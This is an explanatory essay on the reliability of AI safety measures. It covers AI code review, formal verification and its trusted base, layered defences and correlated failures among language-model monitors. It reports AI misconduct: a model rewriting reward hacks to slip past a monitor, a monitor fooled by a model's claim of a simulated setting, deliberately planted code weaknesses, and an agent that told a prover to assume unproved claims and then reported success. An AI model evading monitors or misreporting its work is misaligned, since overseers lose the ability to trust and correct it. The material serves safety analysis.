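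AI systems can also do much of the reviewing, and sometimes nobody else could. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, an initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then read more closely. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than eighty years of full-time work.

In the made-up example, an AI reviewer that caught 90% of the faults the human reviewers missed would reduce the 15 faulty changes to 1.5, which is fewer than the company had before it used AI. For a different kind of review, Anthropic reports that a main component of its training monitor was tested on a set of realistic reward hacks and caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. One of the misses stemmed from an instruction that people had written in the training prompt, which described that hack as permissible.

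An AI reviewer's errors may not be independent of the author's. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview repeatedly rewrite transcripts of detected hacks, with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. In another test, Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed one of the four incidents. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

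Redwood Research worries that AI systems mainly try to do well on what training might check, so they could easily overlook an error like the exposed reasoning. The calculation also changes if the AI writing the code is trying to hide a fault, because it would choose one that the reviewer is likely to miss. Anthropic counts deliberately planted weaknesses in code among the ways a model could cause harm, though it judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low.

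There is also good evidence that AI systems can help remove mistakes that people have missed for years. In 2024 Google used language models to write new automated tests for widely used free software. The tests exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Google thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades, even though many programmers had read the code. Better tools for finding faults can therefore keep reducing the number of faults in a program that changes slowly. The same tools also help an attacker, or an AI system working against its safeguards, to find an input in D before anyone has fixed the fault.

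AI-written code weakens the claim that a human programmer's error rate limits a safety technique, but people still have to decide what the technique should do. Khlaaf warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended, since what they intended may cause harm. Even if an AI had written perfect code for OpenAI's summariser, the labelers would still have rewarded copying. Someone at the company also has to decide that its monitor should raise an alert at a danger score of 70, and a proof that the code matches its specification would not show that 70 was the right number.

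## What mathematical proof removes and what it leaves

Testing and review can reveal faults in a program, but neither can show that none are left. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far more than anyone could try. Formal verification covers every input by reasoning about the program instead of running it. Someone writes a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and a proof that the program meets it. A computer then checks the proof.

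### How a proof covers every input

Suppose the company's programmer writes the specification "Every act on the alert list has a danger score of 70 or above", and then this program:

```
function find_alerts(acts):
    alerts = empty list
    for each act in acts:
        if score(act) > 90: add act to alerts
    return alerts
```

The proof relies on the fact that every act on the list scores 70 or above throughout the program's run. This is true at the start because the list is empty. Each pass through the loop adds either nothing or an act that scores above 90, so it stays true after every pass. It is therefore true at the end, however many acts the program has checked.

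The proof is correct, but an act that scores 85 will never reach the person at the alert desk. The specification limits which acts may be on the list but doesn't require any to be there, so even a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. If the programmer added "and every act that scores 70 or above is on the list", the proof would fail at the line containing 90, exposing the mistake. The longer specification still wouldn't cover how soon the list has to arrive, or whether the score measures danger.

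In a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the proof checker examines every step. Other tools produce a logical formula that is satisfiable only if some input makes the code break its specification, pass it to a program called a solver, and accept the code if the solver answers "unsatisfiable". One weakness of this method, which Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, is that a bare "unsatisfiable" gives people nothing to inspect, whereas a "satisfiable" answer can come with an example that anyone can check.

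### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof to hold on the real machine. One of the best-documented examples is the trusted base of seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs separate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, always follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

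The project's current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the following:

| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into the right initial state |
| Processor and caches | They behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with them |
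| Other devices | Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel |
| Virtual memory | The team thought of every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe |
| Proof checker | The logic is consistent, and Isabelle checked this proof correctly |

For the proof to guarantee that secrets do not leak in practice, the hardware model would also have to include every channel through which they could leak. The project's model is known to leave out timing.

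The specification has to be right too. The project still tests its verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

Further proofs can shrink a trusted base. On some processors, seL4 no longer depends on a correct compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. The seL4 team has also verified an earlier version of the start-up code. But the team accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and a cosmic ray that changes memory would break them.

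The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in its kernel. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The project made this count itself and counted only departures from the specification as defects, so the count would not include unwelcome behaviour that the specification allows.

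### Two searches for bugs in proved software

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it alongside ordinary compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

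Csmith also found bugs in CompCert at first, but they lay outside the proof. Several were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. Two others arose because the formal model of a PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In response, CompCert's developers fixed bugs and extended the proof. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's.

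In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate to store data. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools, and one of these tools could report success after the prover had crashed.

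They found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. The proofs had therefore removed a difficult class of fault. But faults in the connecting code can still crash a user's server, so a failure rate for the whole system has to include them. All three systems were research prototypes, and a commercial product might have had more thoroughly tested connecting code.

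### When AI writes the program and the proof

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and because proofs required so much work, formal verification was long limited to a few critical programs. AI systems have sharply reduced the effort required. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by researchers at the Beneficial AI Foundation and elsewhere, uses the term "vericoding" for having AI write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified existing encryption code in 11.4 hours for about $467. People still supplied the specifications of the top-level functions and a library of facts that the system assumed without proof.

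AI-written proofs leave the same kinds of gap as human ones. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write nearly all of about 78,000 lines of security software. The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, which are the individual claims it has to establish, but two serious defects got through:

- In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The initial handshake succeeded because it did not use those keys. The first encrypted message then failed when the program talked to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation by other people.
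- An encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which was right only for the smallest of the standard's key sizes. Published test answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The agents had proved that neither program would crash or misuse memory, but not that either computed the right thing. If the agent had written both ends of the login program, both would probably have swapped the fields in the same way, and the test would have passed.

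The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some obligations it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He could not ban all such exclusions because some parts of the software legitimately need them.

Verified code written by AI has also done well under attack. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent tested the program on about 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip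 that reads archive files, which the ten agents had not verified.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the program makes files smaller or that other programs can read them. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so those two properties need separate evidence.

### Faults in specifications and proof checkers

Specifications contain ordinary mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI systems to audit 161 programming problems, each with a formal specification that a person had written as the correct answer. The researchers judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. These were small exercises, so the rate does not carry over to software like seL4, whose specification experts have studied for years. The audit does show that people can easily write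 a wrong specification that looks right.

Experts make such mistakes in important software too. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of an encryption library. One was a wrong rounding constant, so decompressing 0 could give 832 instead of 0. The program itself was right, so a complete proof that it met this specification should have been impossible. Nobody noticed, because the default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and the documentation listed them as complete. The same settings hid a false claim that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's makers, but readers can check the formulas it printed against the published standard.

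Proof checkers can be wrong as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the proof exploited one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. In September, Lean (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher, using the company's internal models, had found three more ways to prove a false statement. Machine Logic's post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4.

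The three bugs from September affect only proofs deliberately constructed to exploit them, so an honest programmer is unlikely to trigger one. That is less reassuring when the proof comes from an AI system that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes one defence, in which a solver must supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning, and its answer counts only if a verified checker approves the certificate. AI agents wrote the checkers, usually two for each format, and a person reviewed the specifications. The project exposed defects in five solvers and three older proof checkers. When Philipp deliberately broke one of the new checkers so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, it still passed verification, because the proof did not yet cover the command that reported the result.

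### Proposals to rest AI safety on proof

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on formal verification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. An AI system that designed a program or device would also have to supply a proof, and a simple checker would reject any design without a valid proof, so people would not have to trust the AI system. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area, after a set time or on a remote command.

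Tegmark also hopes to replace neural networks with code that people can verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that extracted the algorithm learnt by a network trained to add numbers and converted it into a Python program. His team then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. He called this a toy example.

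Researchers can also prove properties of small networks directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Because this property only concerns a score, proving that the aircraft will not collide would also require a model of how they fly.

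*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives such models a central place. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may establish a limit on risk instead of perfect safety. If W is the world model and δ the acceptable risk, the verifier has to show that

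P(the system violates the specification, according to W) ≤ δ.

For an AI system that runs hospital ventilators, W would describe how patients' lungs respond to air pressure. A proof with δ equal to 1 in a million would limit the risk to real patients only if W described their lungs well enough.

### The objections and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

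Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Engineers also don't have to prove things about arbitrary systems, since they can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. This is a good answer for a circuit breaker but a weaker one for a hospital or a financial market, because designers cannot simplify the patients or traders involved.

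Dickson's example of harmful DNA shows that the difficulty of a proof depends on what it has to establish. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion far more complicated ones. A commenter objected that the proposal was only for a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That synthesiser has to compare each order with a list, which doesn't require simulating a body. The narrower proof seems achievable, but it would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

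Harm is difficult to specify for a further reason. To prove that a program will never damage another company's database, someone would have to include that database in the model, along with bugs that its own makers haven't found. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. The paper treats the true answer about what is harmful as a random variable O and the AI system's specification as I, and claims that

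I(O; I) < H(O),

where H(O) measures the uncertainty about the true answer and I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification removes. The result depends on the assumption that the available information leaves some doubt about what counts as harm. That is plausible, but the inequality gives no minimum size for the gap. It rules out a perfect specification of harm without showing that a very good one is impossible. Young recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which someone can specify without defining harm.

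Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer running it. He concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but a proof about the tamper sensor would rely on a model of how the sensor and the attack work.

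Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. A proof about the relay that cuts an AI system's power could be valuable even if nobody can prove anything useful about the system itself.

Progress since 2024 has been much faster on proofs than on world models. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification. On the benchmark that Sosso and colleagues audited, the best systems originally completed 1 of 161 problems from start to finish. By 2026, success reached 96% on problems whose specifications were sound. The best AI system also wrote arguably valid specifications for 99% of the problems, so AI may help with specification more than Dickson expected, at least where a short description settles what a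 program should do. Industry has adopted some of these methods. Lean (2026) describes verified code in an Amazon privacy service and the verification of Microsoft's main encryption library. All of this work concerns software whose task people can state exactly, and they cannot state "do no harm" that exactly.

### Whether a proved program has a failure floor

A program with no faults is a counterexample to the premise that every part has a failure floor above zero, if the program is counted separately from the computer. It gives the right output every time on hardware that works correctly, so its failure probability is exactly zero. The majority voter with eight input combinations and a corrected version of the five lines above could easily be such programs. Some much larger programs may also have no faults, including the verified part of seL4.

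Programs run on computers, and computers fail, as a defender of the premise could answer. But the minimum risk of failure would then come from the hardware, where redundancy helps against random faults, and not from the programmers whom Cappelen and colleagues list as a bottleneck.

A proof still leaves doubt about whether a particular program is free of faults, because the specification may omit something or the proof checker may have a bug. A company has the same kind of doubt about whether its monitor is among the 19 in 20 that are sound. A second proof checker, or a test against software that other people wrote, can reduce this doubt, but it doesn't make a sound program more reliable. Turning the remaining doubt into a justified failure probability is a separate problem.

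In the company's monitor, a proof could cover the code that compares a danger score with 70 and the timer that stops the AI system when its permission expires. It could not cover the judgement of whether an act scores 85 or 20, because nobody has written a specification of "dangerous" to prove it against. Programs that make this judgement may well have a failure floor, but it would come from the difficulty of the task, not the fallibility of the programmers.

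## What layers add when their failures are shared

Nobody can prove that a monitor will recognise every dangerous act, but a company can add other protections. How much these add depends on how often they and the monitor all fail together. For ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10, Dung and Mai calculate the chance that all ten fail together only at the two extremes. It is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they always coincide.

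### A small shared cause

Reliability engineers often describe the cases in between with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share b of each layer's failures comes from a cause that strikes all the layers at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If there are n layers and each fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is approximately

bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ.

If b is 0.01, 99% of each layer's failures are independent of the other layers. With ten layers that each fail 1 time in 10, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 1 in 10 billion. All ten layers therefore fail together about 1 time in 1,000, which is ten million times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

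| Layers | No failures shared | 1% shared | 10% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

When the layers share 1% of their failures, the second and third layers together still make harm about fifty times less likely. The fifth and later layers add almost no protection, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To get the risk below 1 in a million with layers like these, the company would have to keep shared failures to at most 1 in 100,000 of each layer's failures.

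It would be more effective to find a layer that the shared cause cannot affect. If one of the ten layers is unaffected and also fails 1 time in 10, the chance of harm falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Adding a hundred more layers that share the cause would not achieve that. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

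The beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, when a real one might disable four out of ten, and it gives no way to work out b. But it does show the kind of limit that the argument about bottlenecks needs. Adding layers of the same kind cannot lower the term bp, so a stack of protections would have a minimum failure probability unless designers could keep reducing b.

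### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

One way to reduce b might be to have different people build each layer without talking to each other. Software engineers tried this with "N-version programming", in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates expected the programs to fail independently, or nearly so.

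Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The task came from an aerospace company, and the researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email to avoid giving accidental hints.

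Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million new cases. They compared the 241 results that each program produced per case with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such cases would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

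Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, where independence predicts less than one. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

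The students' backgrounds do not easily explain this, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

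Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. The faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for the inputs on which they failed together.

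A majority vote still helped. The average program failed on about 0.07% of cases, and the average voting group of three failed on about 0.004%, so voting made failure nearly twenty times less likely. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure more than 600 times less likely.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a "casual programming process", that 200 test cases were too few, and that the task was too small to allow real variety. They also cited their own study, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Those programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

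Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 cases, and that the programs failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The six-language study counted identical faults, which does not show how often programs fail together, and did not publish failure rates. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ.

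They also pointed to a larger study led by NASA's David Eckhardt, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using methods close to those of the UCLA group, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. On average, a single program failed on 0.6% of cases and a group of three failed on 0.02%, so voting made failure about thirty times less likely.

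The NASA result makes it hard to blame the coincident failures on careless students. Better methods might still reduce the number of shared faults, as the critics argued, and Knight and Leveson said that nobody had yet run a controlled experiment to find out. They claimed only that independence did not hold for the program they tested, and wrote that the result might not extend to others. All the programs were short, and nearly all the programmers had little professional experience.

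Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that separate versions clearly increase reliability, but that experts disagree on how much. For any particular system, someone has to assess how strongly the failures depend on each other, which is hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

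N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have started to experiment with writing many versions from the same specification. But if a single model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

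### Why separate work fails on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make separately written programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Among everyone who might write a program for some task, θ(x) is the share whose program would fail on input x. This is the input's difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee call its "intensity".

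If the company picks two programmers at random and they work separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in real use gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be (mean of θ)². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers do not copy each other, use the same textbook or misread the same sentence.

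Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input 1 time in 10, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails 1 time in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together 1 time in a million. But both can fail only on a hard input, where they fail together 1 time in 100, so overall they fail together 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times more often.

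A failure of the first version is a sign that the input is hard, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Knight and Leveson's results show the same effect. A randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of the cases, but if another program had failed on a case, the chance rose to about 1.8%.

In this example, each additional version still makes it ten times less likely that all of them fail, though the factor would be a thousand if their failures were independent. Adding versions stops helping only if some inputs make every version fail. If 1 input in 100,000 has a difficulty of 1, all the versions will fail together at least 1 time in 100,000, however many there are.

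The beta-factor model is a special case of this one, with only two kinds of occasion, a rare kind on which every layer fails and an ordinary kind on which all the layers are equally likely to fail. In the more general model, situations that would defeat any monitor or reader anyone could supply could limit how reliable a stack of AI safeguards can get. An act whose harm nobody yet understands might be one such situation.

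### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model leaves the programmers free to work however they like. The company could instead require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. An input now has one difficulty for programs written with method A and another for programs written with method B, and the chance that one of each fails together is

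mean of θ_A × θ_B = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions can do better than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

For example, one of the company's monitors might read what the AI system writes, while the other tracks only which files move across the network. Suppose that 1% of dangerous acts are hard for each monitor to detect, and that each misses 1 in 10 of those and catches all the others. If the same acts are hard for both, both monitors miss 1 dangerous act in 10,000, as before. If no act is hard for both, at least one monitor catches every act. If 1% of the acts that are hard for one are also hard for the other, both miss 1 act in a million, the same rate as if their misses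 were independent.

If the overlap is smaller than that, the pair misses fewer acts than two independent monitors would. But the company would have to know how much overlap there is, and it is least likely to hear about the acts that both monitors miss. A design that uses different methods can therefore be much more reliable than anyone can show.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware. Identical parts tend to fail together when their chance of failure varies with the conditions they work in. A hot day, for example, can make all of them more likely to fail. Parts with different designs may be sensitive to different conditions. The best way to combine the methods depends on how the system uses them. Littlewood and Miller found optimal combinations for some systems in which one working version is enough, but no simple rule for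 systems in which two of three versions have to agree.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

For AI safety, the question is how much the available techniques overlap. Dung and Mai compared seven of them, all of which try to make an AI system safe through its training or design:

- **Human feedback** is the training that OpenAI used on GPT-2, in which people judge the model's outputs.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of the people with another AI system that follows written principles.
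- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
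- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

For each technique, they asked whether it might fail under seven conditions. Developers might be unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the lost performance (cost). AI systems might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps (capability). They might start pretending early in training that they share human goals (deception), or work together against the people who want them to check each other (collusion). Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in many other areas (spread). Judging work might not be much easier than doing it (judging). A model might apply what it learnt in safety training to new situations in a dangerous way (generalisation).

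In the table below, ✗ means the technique might fail under that condition, a dash means the condition is not a particular problem for it, and a question mark means Dung and Mai found the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
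| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the training process the three techniques share, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text and then gets feedback on its behaviour. A company that used all three could believe it had three layers of protection when it had little more than one. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they are expensive, and companies racing each other may not pay for them.

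Of the techniques in the table, debate and representation engineering complement each other best. The only condition that definitely threatens both is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two, although as far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model. Two techniques may also be hard to combine if they depend on different ways of training a model.

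Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning from published research, not by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries could easily change. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, testing and rules imposed from outside, which might have quite different weaknesses from training, so the table gives little information about the company's monitor and switch.

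A more basic limit is that the table contains no probabilities. A ✗ could mean that a technique is certain to fail in that condition or only that it has some chance of failing, so the same table is consistent with very different chances of all the techniques failing together. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that models generalise dangerously. If all six vulnerable techniques then fail for certain, they fail together 1 time in 20. If each fails half the time, independently of the others, they all fail together about 1 time in 1,300.

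The column headings are also broad. Models trained with debate and models altered by representation engineering might both generalise badly, but in different situations, so that each technique worked where the other failed. Conversely, techniques that look different can turn out to work in much the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed adding it to training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a later study found that the two worked similarly.

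### How alike the errors of language models are

If one AI system watches another, the protection depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this overlap in mistakes on ordinary test questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

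Using models from different companies helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

These figures describe which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong. A monitor that either raises an alert or doesn't has only one way to miss an act, so the figures don't directly show how often two monitors would miss the same act. The company would need to know how often both are wrong at once.

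Goel and colleagues started from a measure that addresses this. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

Suppose two monitors each judge 90% of dangerous acts correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Both then miss 5.5% of dangerous acts instead of 1%, and the second monitor catches only 45% of what the first misses.

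Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a different model design did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

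They also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that shares a model's mistake will tend to mark it as correct, and a monitor might let a dangerous act through for the same reason.

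Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that works much like a stack of layers. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking randomly and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. With language models, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so this is not an error rate, but it does show that decisions by 20 AI systems can be far from independent.

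The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tests were multiple-choice exams. Current models are far more capable, so their errors may be even more alike if the trend has continued. Spotting a dangerous act also differs from answering an exam question, and a developer could train a monitor to catch what other monitors miss. The studies are a good reason to measure how often two monitors fail together before counting them as two layers.

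### What one company's layers have in common

Layers with different methods may still depend on the same things. In a typical company, they might share:

- **One codebase.** The monitor and the timer that stops the AI system when its permission expires may both use the same piece of code to read messages. An update that breaks this code could disable both.
- **One cluster.** If the monitors run on the same group of computers, a full disk or a wrong network setting can stop all of them.
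- **One team.** The same few people may set the alert threshold, write the readers' manual and choose the tests. If a kind of harm does not occur to them, no layer will look for it.
- **One model family.** The AI system, its monitor and the AI that reviews the monitor's code may all be versions of one model, with the same training data and the same blind spots.

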